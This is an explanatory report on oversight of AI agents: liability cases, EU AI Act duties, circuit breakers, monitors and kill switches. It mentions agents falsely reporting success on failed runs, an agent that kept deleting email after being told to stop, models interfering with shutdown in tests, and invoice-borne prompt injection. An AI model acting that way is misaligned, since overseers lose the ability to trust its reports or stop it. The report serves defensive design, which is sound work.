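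Buyers often have too little public information to judge an agent in advance. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found no public information for 135 of 240 safety entries. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and only four agents had a safety report covering the whole agent rather than just the model inside it.

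The findings on traceability were also mixed. Ten agents gave users detailed records of their actions and showed their reasoning, while six showed only a summary of their reasoning. For many business agents, the researchers couldn't establish whether a customer could monitor individual runs. Outsiders had even less information. Seven agents had stable, published technical details that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically.

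These figures measure what developers publish, and the researchers did not test the agents. A large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement. The Index also cannot show how many companies have named an owner for each agent they run, because that would require information from inside those companies.

Even a willing vendor may be unable to fully explain what its agent did. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's business agents as a joint product of the platform and its customer. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect the underlying OpenAI model. If such an agent sends a damaging email, HubSpot, the customer and OpenAI may each hold part of the explanation.

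### What courts have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an early case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to avoid liability for its chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died in November 2022, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied on time, but Air Canada refused because its policy ruled out claims after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page with the correct policy.

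Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over the chatbot's accuracy, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

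Moffatt needed only a screenshot to establish Air Canada's liability. The airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and nobody explained why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. But the case has limited force as a precedent because it was a small claim and the chatbot only gave information, rather than taking action.

A German court has since rejected a similar argument that a chatbot is a third party, according to DLA Piper (2026). The court prohibited the false claims but allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question was new. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is bound when a human agent signs a contract in its name. Schneier and Sanders warn that a softer rule for AI would reward companies for replacing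 people with software that nobody has to answer for.

If AI agents are treated like human agents, a company may have to answer for acts it did not authorise. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* distinguishes actual authority, which is what a business has allowed its chatbot to do, from apparent authority, which is what the business has led customers to believe it can do. If the invoice agent emails a supplier to accept a 10% price rise against its instructions, it has no actual authority. But if the company has always settled prices through that mailbox, the supplier could argue that it reasonably relied on the message. Restricting the agent to a few fixed messages would help, but the gateway's payment limits would not, because the supplier cannot see them.

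A contract with the vendor would not defeat the supplier's claim either, since the supplier never signed it. At best, it would let the company recover some of the money from the vendor afterwards.

Courts have also begun to consider the developer's liability. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an agent that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued under federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, and in March 2026 a judge granted an injunction barring the agent from customers' accounts, but stays pending appeal kept it from taking effect. On 4 August the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. It found that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, partly because information from the screen passed through the user's own device (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The court described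 the agent as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2026).

A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that runs entirely on its developer's servers. The ruling also concerns only who "accessed" a computer under two anti-hacking laws, and only whether Amazon was likely to win. The law firm ZwillGen reads it as suggesting that developers are not automatically responsible for what their agents do, while leaving wider questions of responsibility open.

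Vendors cannot count on similar treatment under other laws. Job applicants have accused Workday, which sells candidate-screening software, of discrimination. A US court let the claims proceed on the theory that Workday's tool acted as an agent of the employers using it, according to PYMNTS. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. An employer and its vendor could each face a claim over the same rejected applicant.

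### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns some of these duties before any harm occurs, but most apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of certain regulated products or serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as choosing among job applicants. Paying suppliers is not on that list, so the invoice agent is probably not high-risk.

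The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of an organisation that deploys a high-risk system. The organisation must follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. If it finds a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities and any importer or distributor. An employer must also inform workers before using such a system on them.

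Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the vendor holds the logs, the deployer needs a contract that gives it access. Six months may be too short for the deployer's own purposes, since an annual audit could uncover a fraud that began ten months earlier.

According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, a company needs more than an organisation chart to prove oversight. It should be able to show who the reviewer is, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, and where a problem goes next. Many mid-sized firms have a record-keeping policy but can't show that it covers a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

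These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems already in use on the relevant date will generally be exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must ensure compliance by 2 August 2030. Providers and deployers of ordinary systems such as the invoice agent already have a lighter duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI.

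A deployer can also take on the heavier duties of a provider. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this can happen when a company changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. If the invoice company adapted its agent to rank applicants for an accounting job, it could take on the provider's obligations even though it had bought the agent.

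Under the draft, a vendor that markets a general-purpose agent for almost any task cannot avoid the high-risk rules merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Its other materials must be consistent with the exclusion. This should make it harder for a vendor to promote an agent for recruitment and then leave the customer with all the duties.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts untraceably. It recommends that providers start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. The conclusion depends on the drift being untraceable, so providers also have a strong reason to record and test each version. Even with good records, it can be hard to decide when an agent has become a modified product, because its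 memory may gradually change how it works without a new release.

### The moral crumple zone

Naming a person in the log does not ensure that the right person takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people may blame an automated system's failure on a human operator who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

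One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew lost control. Much of the coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish points out that automation had changed their job, leaving them with little practice at the manual flying they suddenly had to do.

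The invoice company could easily create a crumple zone. Suppose its purchasing manager approves 40 payments a day on top of her normal work. She approves a forged invoice for €6,000 after 16 seconds, the median time that Hossain and colleagues found for a conventional prompt. The log contains her name, the time and the word "approved". It omits the director who gave her the job without reducing her other duties, and the team that left the delivery record out of the request. The clearest evidence therefore points to her, although she had perhaps the least control over how the system worked.

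In the Amazon ruling, the court treated the user as the person who accessed the website, although it did not hold any user liable. Staufer and colleagues found that Comet's users had no way to take part once a task was under way. If other courts extended the ruling's reasoning to the harm an agent causes, users could become answerable for steps they had no practical chance to stop.

The law often makes the organisation pay, not its employees. Air Canada had to compensate Moffatt, for example, and no employee had to pay. This answers Elish's objection about liability but not about accountability inside a company, which can compensate a supplier and then dismiss the purchasing manager.

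Another response is to give the overseer real control, as the AI Act's requirements on competence, authority and support are meant to do. IMDA describes how X0PA, a recruitment software company, trains recruiters to recognise cases that its agents handle badly, such as unusual career paths, and lets them override recommendations. Training does little, though, for an approver who has too many requests to review. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command even though they had the authority to refuse it.

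Better logs could also protect the approver. If they record what the request showed her, how many others she handled that day and who set her workload, an investigator can trace a failure to the decisions that shaped her approval. The company would have to log its own choices as carefully as the agent's actions, including who set the €2,000 threshold and who accepted the remaining risk. The auditor has reason to ask for these records because managers may be reluctant to create them about themselves.

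An operator can still be at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona. US investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of drivers. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but did not charge the company. The driver neglected a real duty, and Uber had put one person in a role where inattention was predictable.

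A fair inquiry at the invoice company would therefore examine whether the purchasing manager had the information, time, skill and authority to stop the payment. If the request showed that no furniture had arrived and she had ten minutes to consider it, she bears much of the blame. Most of the blame belongs to the people who designed the request if it showed only a supplier's name and an amount.

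## Circuit breakers: automatic halts on defined triggers

An inquiry like this begins after the money has been lost, but a circuit breaker acts while a fault is still happening, without anyone having to notice it first.

A company that sets up a breaker decides four things. The signal is the quantity that software measures, such as euros paid in the past hour. The trigger is the value that causes a halt. The scope is what stops, which may be one tool, one agent or every agent the company runs. The rule for resuming may be a timer, a successful trial or a named person's decision. In the invoice example, the gateway could add up payments over the past hour, trip at €45,000, block only the payment tool, and keep it blocked until the agent's owner has examined the recent payments. The agent could still match invoices to orders during the halt.

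AI researchers also use the name "circuit breakers" for an unrelated method that alters a model's internal representations to prevent harmful output.

### From fuse boxes to software

An electrical circuit breaker cuts off excessive current before the wiring overheats, and somebody then resets it by hand. Stock exchanges borrowed the idea after the crash of October 1987. US exchanges now generally halt share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%.

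Software engineers had a different problem. When a program calls a remote service that has stopped responding, each call waits until it times out. The waiting calls use up memory and connections, so the failure can spread to the program that made them. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* with popularising the remedy, a breaker that rejects further calls after too many failures. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes its three states:

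| State | What happens to calls | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | They go through, and the breaker counts recent failures | Too many failures within a set period open the breaker |
| Open | They fail immediately | A timer runs out, and the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | A few go through as a trial | Enough successes close the breaker, and any failure reopens it |

The terms "open" and "closed" come from electrical circuits, where current flows only when the circuit is closed. *HiveMind* (2026), a system that schedules requests from many agents at once, uses typical settings. Its breaker opens when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, rejects all requests for ten seconds, then lets one through as a trial.

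The waiting period limits how rapidly a breaker can switch on and off when a service keeps failing and recovering. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) also restores traffic to a recovered tool gradually, over several successful calls, so that a sudden rush doesn't make it fail again.

These breakers protect a program from a faulty service, but an agent's breaker often has to protect the bank and the company from a faulty agent. The half-open state is less useful here, because if the invoice agent makes one trial payment and the bank accepts it, that shows only that the bank's service is working, not that the payment was correct. Automatic resumption therefore suits tool failures, while a halt on payments should last until a person has found the cause.

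### A spending cap, minute by minute

Suppose a software fault makes the invoice agent pay 20 invoices a minute instead of one every 72 seconds. At an average of €600 per invoice, the company pays out €12,000 a minute. If staff take three minutes to detect the fault and two more to stop the agent, the total reaches €60,000.

Adding a cap of €45,000 per rolling hour, one and a half times the normal rate, limits the loss. If the agent has already paid €30,000 in the past hour, it can pay only €15,000 more. The fault would use that up in 75 seconds, tripping the breaker before anyone has noticed a problem. The cap offers less protection first thing in the morning, when nothing has been spent and the fault could pay out the full €45,000 in just under four minutes.

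A rolling hour is the past 60 minutes at any given moment. If the count restarted on the hour instead, a fault could cause payments of €45,000 just before ten o'clock and another €45,000 just after.

The breaker must also stay open once it has tripped. If the gateway only refused payments that exceeded the cap, it would accept new ones as older payments dropped out of the rolling total, and the fault could continue to cause losses of up to €45,000 every hour.

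Legitimate payouts can also reach the same cap and trip the breaker. If month-end brings three times the normal volume, the agent pays out €90,000 an hour and reaches the cap 30 minutes into the day. The company could raise the cap to €135,000 on those dates, but a fault could then cost three times as much before the breaker tripped.

Counting payments per minute separates the two cases better. Even at month-end the agent pays only two or three invoices a minute, while the fault causes 20 payments a minute. A limit of five payments in any minute would stop the fault in about 15 seconds, after some €3,000. It would not interrupt month-end work as long as the agent spreads payments evenly instead of sending them in batches. The spending cap is still needed for slower faults. A fault that caused four payments a minute would stay within the rate limit but reach €45,000 in 19 minutes.

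If the company runs several copies of the agent, the copies need a shared spending total. Otherwise, three copies could each spend the last €2,000 under the cap. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes software that prevents this by reserving part of a budget before a call and settling the actual amount afterwards. An agent also can't get more attempts by changing its name, because the counter covers the whole run.

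### Exact counts and statistical guesses

Money is only one of the signals a company can use:

| Trigger | Example for the invoice agent | Exact or estimated? |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | €45,000 in a rolling hour | Exact |
| Number of calls | More than 30 tool calls for one invoice | Exact |
| Rate of changes | More than five payments in a minute | Exact |
| Policy refusals | Three blocked attempts to change bank details | Exact |
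| Tool errors | Ten of the last 20 calls to the bank failed | Exact, if the tool reports its errors correctly |
| Failed attempts | Third failure to match the same invoice to an order | Exact if software can verify the failure, otherwise estimated |
| Unusual behaviour | Emails to many suppliers the agent has never contacted | Estimated |

An exact figure can still be weak evidence of a fault. The company can know that its agent paid €45,000 in an hour without knowing whether any of the payments was wrong.

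Two works from October 2026 give similar lists of triggers. Podala Narasimha suggests a breaker that opens when an agent exceeds its budget for tool calls, changes, model text or spending. It also opens after repeated policy refusals, repeated failed repairs of the same thing, or a change that does not improve the problem that prompted it. For example, an agent might keep restarting a program when the fault is in a database. Darapaneni and colleagues add behavioural anomalies to the list, and want an organisation's governance body to own the triggers instead of leaving them as numbers in a developer's code. Neither work reports how often its triggers fire or how often they are wrong.

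Limits on calls and spending catch failures that produce no errors. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026) retells an account of two agents that passed messages back and forth for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill while every health check passed. A breaker that counted errors would not have tripped, because no call failed. The account is second-hand, but the mechanism is plausible. *SPOQ* (2026) recommends graded spending limits, with a warning at 80% of the budget, slower service at 90% and a halt at 100%.

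Costs can rise faster than the number of calls, because the model usually rereads its earlier results at every step. If each of *N* calls adds *T* units of text, the extra text the company pays to process is:

*T* × *N*(*N* − 1)/2

With 1,000 units per call, ten calls add 45,000 units and 20 calls add 190,000. An attacker who controls an outside service can exploit this by returning large results that ask the agent to fetch another page. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured such attacks. The most expensive session cost $3.40, while an ordinary one cost at most $0.025.

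Limiting an agent's tool calls may do little harm to the quality of its answers. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) tested an agent that answered questions about a simulated factory. The agent averaged 11 tool calls per question, and a limit of three rounds of calls cut this to four. The paper checked 24 answers against the factory's database and found that the limit had not made any of them factually different, though three grouped the figures differently, for example by week instead of by day.

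Agents rarely impose such limits on themselves. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents whose information source had stopped returning anything useful. Even after judging five results in a row useless, they seldom stopped querying it and answered. Agents told their budget mostly stopped when it ran out. A software-enforced rule raised their success rate in most tests, although the result for Claude Sonnet 5 narrowly missed statistical significance.

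A jump in refused calls is a strong sign of prompt injection, according to Podala Narasimha. But an attacker could exploit a breaker that trips on refusals. Hidden text in a supplier's emailed invoice might make the agent attempt three forbidden actions. If the breaker then stopped all payments, that one email would shut down the accounts department. The first halt should probably cover only the task that produced the refusals.

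Some tool errors are more serious than others. Fowler gives an example in which a breaker trips after ten timeouts but after only three failed connections. It also matters where attempts are counted. In one experiment in *Token Budgets* (2026), a model kept writing malformed tool calls, and the software around it ran out of retries and crashed before its step limit could take effect. None of the ten runs finished. A gateway should therefore count every attempt, including those that fail.

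Unusual behaviour is the hardest signal to define. *CURA* (2026) monitors agents that operate a computer screen and combines signs such as the effort spent and changes on the screen into a running risk score. Small deviations can add up to a score that crosses the alarm threshold, which the researchers set using successful runs so that few of those would raise an alarm. An outside monitor is useful because the agents' own reports were unreliable. They reported success in 64 of 71 failed runs. Calling in a stronger model after an alarm rescued 23 of 70 failures.

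*AgentTether* (2026) averages an agent's recent scores so that one odd step doesn't trigger an intervention. *Learn then Bet* (2026) lets an operator set a limit on false alarms, but a lower limit means missing more real failures.

### False halts

Suppose the invoice company checks its agent for unusual behaviour once a minute, or 480 times in an eight-hour day. If the check wrongly raises an alarm 0.1% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false halt in a day is:

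1 − 0.999⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 38%

That comes to about 120 false halts in a 250-day working year. If each takes a clerk 20 minutes to resolve, the company loses 40 hours of work a year, which is worthwhile if the check also prevents one loss of €45,000. The larger problem is that staff would see 120 false alarms for each real fault, and might start resetting the breaker without investigating.

The company could require two alarms in a row before a halt. This would almost eliminate false halts if the errors were independent, but consecutive checks use much of the same data, so a harmless anomaly that triggers one will often trigger the next. Waiting for the second alarm would also cost another €12,000 during a real fault.

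Zhang and colleagues offer some of the few measured rates. They tried several triggers on honest work:

| Trigger | Honest runs halted |
|---|---|
| Sudden growth in the text the model has to read | 2 of 1,050 |
| More than five tool steps in a row | 60 of 60 long workflows |
| Spending above $0.10 | 9 of 24 |

The step limit failed because the workflows needed 8 to 12 steps. Applying the limit only when the model's input was also growing removed all 60 halts, and the full set of triggers still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. The researchers designed the new rule using the same 60 workflows, so it may do worse on others.

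All nine halts for overspending came after the agent had completed nine of ten verified milestones. In a second trial, the agent could spend up to $0.16 if other software confirmed its progress, and it finished 22 of 24 tasks instead of 13. Zhang and colleagues caution that the larger budget alone might explain the improvement. For the invoice agent, verified progress could mean payments that match both an order and a delivery. The company could then raise the cap at month-end only for well-documented invoices.

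The growth trigger raised no false alarms in its main set of 210 runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 1.4%. At 480 checks a day, that would mean nearly seven false halts.

The company can avoid much of this uncertainty by running a proposed trigger over its own payments from last year, including every month-end, and counting the halts. It could then add simulated faults and measure how much money would have gone out before each halt. Running the breaker for a few weeks with alerts only would show whether current work still resembles last year's.

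### What follows a halt

A breaker's value also depends on what happens to the halted work. Many monitors restart a task that seems to be failing. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) shows that a monitor with 90% accuracy could lower the success rate by five percentage points or raise it by 35.

Suppose an agent runs 100 tasks, 50 of which would succeed if left alone. The monitor halts 45 of the 50 that would fail and wrongly halts five that would succeed. If all 50 halted tasks are restarted and fail, the monitor has only reduced the number of successes, from 50 to 45. If 80% of the restarted tasks succeed, the total rises to 85.

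*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) expresses the trade-off as a formula. Let *p* be the share of tasks that would fail without intervention, *r* the chance that intervening rescues a failing task, and *d* the chance that it ruins a good one:

*change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d*

Intervention helps only if the share of tasks that would otherwise fail, *p*, is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of failing tasks it rescues and *d* is the share of good tasks it ruins. If it rescues 30% of failing tasks and ruins 10% of good ones, more than a quarter of tasks must be failing for it to help. The same monitor can therefore improve a weak agent's results and worsen a strong agent's.

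Simple monitors can do worse than chance. In one set of runs in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), a monitor stopped 186 tasks, 100 of which the agent would have got wrong. Stopping 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. The monitor mainly detected tool errors, which were a poor guide to wrong answers in those runs.

These results concern completed tasks, where a halt is about as bad as a failure. A payment breaker is more likely to be worthwhile because a false halt delays some invoices by an hour, while a missed fault can lose €12,000 a minute. The breaker can therefore be worth having even if most of its alarms are false, provided that it holds the invoices for review instead of discarding them.

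### How much to stop

In *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022), Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, objects that breakers turn partial failures into complete ones. He describes a database split alphabetically across three machines. If the machine for A to H is overloaded, a breaker for the whole database either cuts off Jane and Tracy as well, though their records are on machines that still work, or ignores the failures and has no effect.

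The invoice company has the same problem when one supplier sends a batch of corrupted invoices. Halting the whole agent would delay every other supplier's payments. A separate breaker for each supplier would confine the halt to that supplier, but a fault that spread small wrong payments over 200 suppliers might then stay below every limit. The company therefore needs a low limit for each supplier and a higher one for the total across all suppliers.

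A circuit breaker on spending should track the total across every agent the company runs. Darapaneni and colleagues describe two purchasing agents that learn to split a budget so that neither reaches its own limit. Each agent's breaker would work as intended, but only the combined total would reveal the overspending.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tiered halts for large networks of agents. The mildest measures slow particular agents or make their transactions more expensive, and the most severe pauses all non-essential activity. Full operation resumes only after somebody has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. The proposal is untested, but slowing an agent is a sensible first step for a company too. If the gateway limited the invoice agent to one payment a minute while staff investigated, a fault would cost €600 a minute instead of €12,000.

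### Lessons from finance

Knight Capital, a US share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because nothing stopped its software automatically. In late July, staff incorrectly installed new code in the program that sent orders to the market. The change set off a defective old function that the firm had left in place, and the program stopped registering when orders had been filled. In the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August, it sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, according to the SEC (2013), the US securities regulator.

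Knight had warnings and a limit, but neither could halt the orders. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that received the unwanted shares exceeded its limit. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the firm had not linked this account to any automatic control and relied on people to watch its exposure.

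US regulators had required such controls since the market access rule took effect in 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls to block erroneous orders, duplicate orders and orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC said that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. The same check works for agents. The invoice company's gateway can compare outgoing payments with incoming matched invoices, and trip on the first payment that has no invoice or repeats an earlier payment. This would catch duplicate payments even if the fault produced them slowly, and a busy month-end would not trip it. It would not catch a forged invoice that matched a real order.

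China's experience shows that a breaker can also change the behaviour it measures. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a market-wide breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. Both limits tripped that day and again on 7 January, less than half an hour after opening, and the regulator suspended the scheme from the following day. It said the breaker had created a "magnet effect", in which investors hurried to sell before trading halted. The two limits were also so close together that a small further fall after the first pause closed the market. Prices were already falling and kept falling later that month, so it is hard to say how much of the selling the breaker caused.

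A limit on an invoice agent may change how the people around it behave, even though the agent itself doesn't panic. If clerks learned that payments stop at €45,000 an hour, some might rush their own suppliers' invoices through first. However, most suppliers can wait a few hours for their money, whereas an exchange that halts trading prevents everyone who has a good reason to sell from doing so. A company can therefore set its limits closer to normal activity than an exchange can.

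### When the breaker itself fails

If the database that holds a spending cap's running total goes down, the breaker should fail closed and halt the agent, because the same outage may have caused a fault in the agent. The total must also be kept across restarts, because otherwise a program that crashed repeatedly could get a new €45,000 allowance each time.

Failing closed is easy to get wrong in code. Hemingway recommends it, but in the post's first example the agent keeps running if the setting that should stop it is missing.

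A breaker can also appear to be in place without working. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that its own system did not enforce one of its limits, although everything an operator could inspect looked correct. The paper suggests asking which test would fail if somebody deleted the enforcement. The invoice company could try to pay €45,001 within an hour through a simulated bank and confirm that the gateway refuses. It could then remove the cap and check that the test fails.

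Failing closed means the agent pays nobody while the total is unavailable, so staff need another way to make urgent payments. Some agents also need to wind down safely rather than stop immediately. If the breaker trips after the bank has accepted a payment but before the agent has marked the invoice as paid, the agent may pay it again when work resumes. The gateway should block new payments but let those in progress finish and record the result. Darapaneni and colleagues also recommend that a halt preserve the agent's state and create its own log entry.

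Microsoft suggests that a breaker can store rejected requests and replay them later. This works for requests that read data, but a queue of rejected payments may include those that caused the halt. A person should review and approve the queue before the gateway releases anything from it.

### Undoing what got through

In the earlier example, €15,000 left the company before the breaker tripped. Restoring the payments database to its state before the fault would erase the record of 25 payments without bringing back the money, and the agent might pay the same invoices again. The company instead needs compensating actions, which are new actions that reverse or offset the old ones, such as a refund request or a deduction from the supplier's next bill.

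Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that every tool with a reversible effect provide a compensating action, and that the agent's registered description name that action. The breaker can then start the reversal itself. Automatic reversal suits changes to the company's own records, such as when the agent closes an order by mistake. Before the breaker reverses any supplier payments, a person should check which were wrong, since some of the 25 may have been genuine.

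Compensating actions also need limits. A faulty agent in charge of reversals could demand refunds from hundreds of suppliers who owe nothing, so the company should give the job to different software or to its staff. Each reversal should carry the reference number of the original payment so nobody makes the same correction twice.

Many effects cannot be fully reversed. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that people may have read an email before its sender recalls it. A supplier in a dispute may also keep an overpayment to cover what it says it is owed.

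## Kill switches: stopping an agent by hand

A circuit breaker reacts only to triggers chosen in advance. Suppose the invoice agent starts paying for orders that the company has cancelled, because the order database still lists them as open. The amounts are ordinary, every invoice matches an order, and the payments go out at the usual pace, so no breaker trips. Then a supplier phones to ask why the company has paid it, and the clerk who takes the call realises what is happening. She needs a kill switch, which lets an authorised person stop an agent at once.

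A person decides when to use a kill switch, so they can respond to evidence that software doesn't measure, such as a phone call. But somebody has to notice the problem and be able to act.

In an ordinary shutdown, such as before a software update, the agent can finish its current invoice, record the result and log out. A kill switch is for emergencies, when stopping quickly matters more than stopping in an orderly way. Designers of factory machines make the same choice. An emergency stop may damage the machine, but it must be simple enough for a panicking bystander to use. The emergency stop supplements the machine's guards rather than replacing them, just as the company's kill switch supplements its spending caps.

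### What each kind of stop leaves running

A button marked "stop" could do any of several things:

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing the agent | New steps by this copy, which keeps its memory and credentials | Other copies, sub-agents and scheduled jobs |
| Ending the process | The running program, which loses any working memory nobody saved | Sub-agents on other servers, or a new copy that starts automatically |
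| Revoking credentials | New logins and new access tokens | Tokens already issued, and access through any other credential |
| Cutting network access | All traffic across the cut | Programs on either side of it |
| Emptying the queue | Work that has not started | Work in progress, and anything the agent adds later |

None of these recalls a payment the agent has already sent. If the agent has told the bank to pay 60 invoices that evening, the bank will pay them even if the company switches off all its servers. Somebody has to ask the bank to cancel the payments, so the kill switch instructions should include the bank's emergency number.

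Ending an agent's process can be the least reliable way to stop it, because Kubernetes and similar systems usually restart a program that stops unexpectedly. The clerk might end the process and find the agent paying invoices again a few seconds later. A job scheduled for six o'clock could also start a new copy after everyone has gone home. Pausing the process is often better because it preserves the agent's memory for investigators. Staff should also hold queued payments for review instead of deleting them.

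Shared accounts and sub-agents make revocation harder. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes guidance on the identities of programs and agents, warns that when an agent uses a shared account, revoking one session may leave other access routes open. If the agent works through outside tools or a chain of sub-agents, the security team may have to revoke the parent identity and every credential issued under it at the same time. NHI Mgmt Group also recommends that, after revoking the agent's standing access, the team replace any secrets the agent may have copied or stored.

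For the invoice agent, a sensible order would be to block payments at the gateway, hold the queue, turn off scheduled jobs, revoke the credentials of the agent and its sub-agents, and then pause the agent and save its memory. One button can start all these steps while a clerk phones the bank.

### Why revocation can lag

A bank can check an access token without contacting the authorisation server that issued it. The token carries the issuer's signature and an expiry time, and the bank verifies both. This is quick, and it works even when the issuer is offline. But if the company revokes the token, the bank doesn't find out and keeps accepting it until it expires.

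The extra loss depends on how fast the money is leaving and how long the token has left:

*loss after revocation ≤ loss per minute × minutes left on the token*

The faulty agent from the circuit-breaker example pays out €12,000 a minute. If no breaker or cap stops it, the agent can pay out up to €60,000 more on a five-minute token after the company revokes it, and up to €720,000 more on a one-hour token. If the company revokes the token at a random point in its life, the average further loss is half the maximum, which is €30,000 for the five-minute token and €360,000 for the one-hour token.

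Short-lived tokens help only if the agent can't renew them. If the company cancels one token but leaves the agent's identity valid, the agent's software will request another. The company also has to configure the authorisation server to refuse the agent's new requests.

The bank could instead check the token with the issuer at every call. Revocation would then take effect at the next call, but every payment would have to wait for the issuer's answer, and none could go through while the issuer was down. Some systems reduce the delay by reusing each answer for a minute, which would let the fault cost another €12,000. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, an OpenID Foundation standard, lets an issuer notify other systems when it ends a session, but only if they have signed up to receive the notices.

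A block at the gateway avoids most of this delay, because the company controls the gateway. The agent may still hold a valid token, but the gateway rejects its next payment. If the block takes one second to apply, the fault costs about €200 in that time. But a thief who has copied the token could bypass the gateway and send payments straight to the bank, so the company still has to revoke the token after blocking the agent.

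### Stopping without the agent's cooperation

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop, but this can fail. In a case reported in February 2026, apparently the one Yan describes, an OpenClaw agent kept deleting a Meta researcher's email after she told it to stop. This is one user's experience with one agent, but there are good reasons to expect the same problem elsewhere.

A stop message reaches the model as text, along with everything else the model reads. The surrounding software may not deliver it until the current series of tool calls has finished. The model may then misunderstand it, or follow an instruction hidden in an invoice to finish all payments first. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests.

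The stop should therefore work even if the agent ignores it. Hemingway (2026), in *Should organisations build their own AI kill switches?*, recommends keeping the controls outside the agent's reasoning. The agent also must not be able to change them. If the invoice agent could edit the gateway's rules, start scheduled jobs or issue itself credentials, it could undo a stop by accident while trying to fix what looked like a fault. The company can prevent this by running the kill switch under a separate account that the agent cannot access.

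A kill switch can also fail because its signal never arrives. Many factory emergency stops use a normally closed circuit, so a broken wire stops the machine. The company's gateway could work the same way, allowing payments only while it receives a "run" signal every 30 seconds. If the connection fails, the gateway misses a signal and payments stop. Waiting for a missed signal could cost €6,000 during the fault, so the switch should also send an immediate command to block payments.

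Once the block is in place, staff can still ask the agent to list the invoices it was working on. Even if it doesn't answer, the block prevents any more money from leaving the company.

### When other work depends on the agent

Stopping an agent can itself cause harm. NHI Mgmt Group, drawing on a blog post by the software vendor Cerbos, argues that a kill switch also halts the agent's workflow, discards its context and can create a second incident. A hospital's agent might stop halfway through ordering medicines. The invoice company faces a milder risk, since a supplier waiting for payment might hold back parts the factory needs.

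NHI Mgmt Group proposes a "dimmer switch" that reduces an agent's access in stages, so that it can continue working under tighter limits. A policy service outside the agent makes the changes, which take effect immediately, leave a record and are easy to reverse. The invoice company could define these stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Most it could pay in an hour without approval |
|---|---|---|
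| Normal | Pay invoices of up to €2,000 without approval | €45,000, the spending cap |
| Restricted | Make one payment a minute, of up to €200 | €12,000 |
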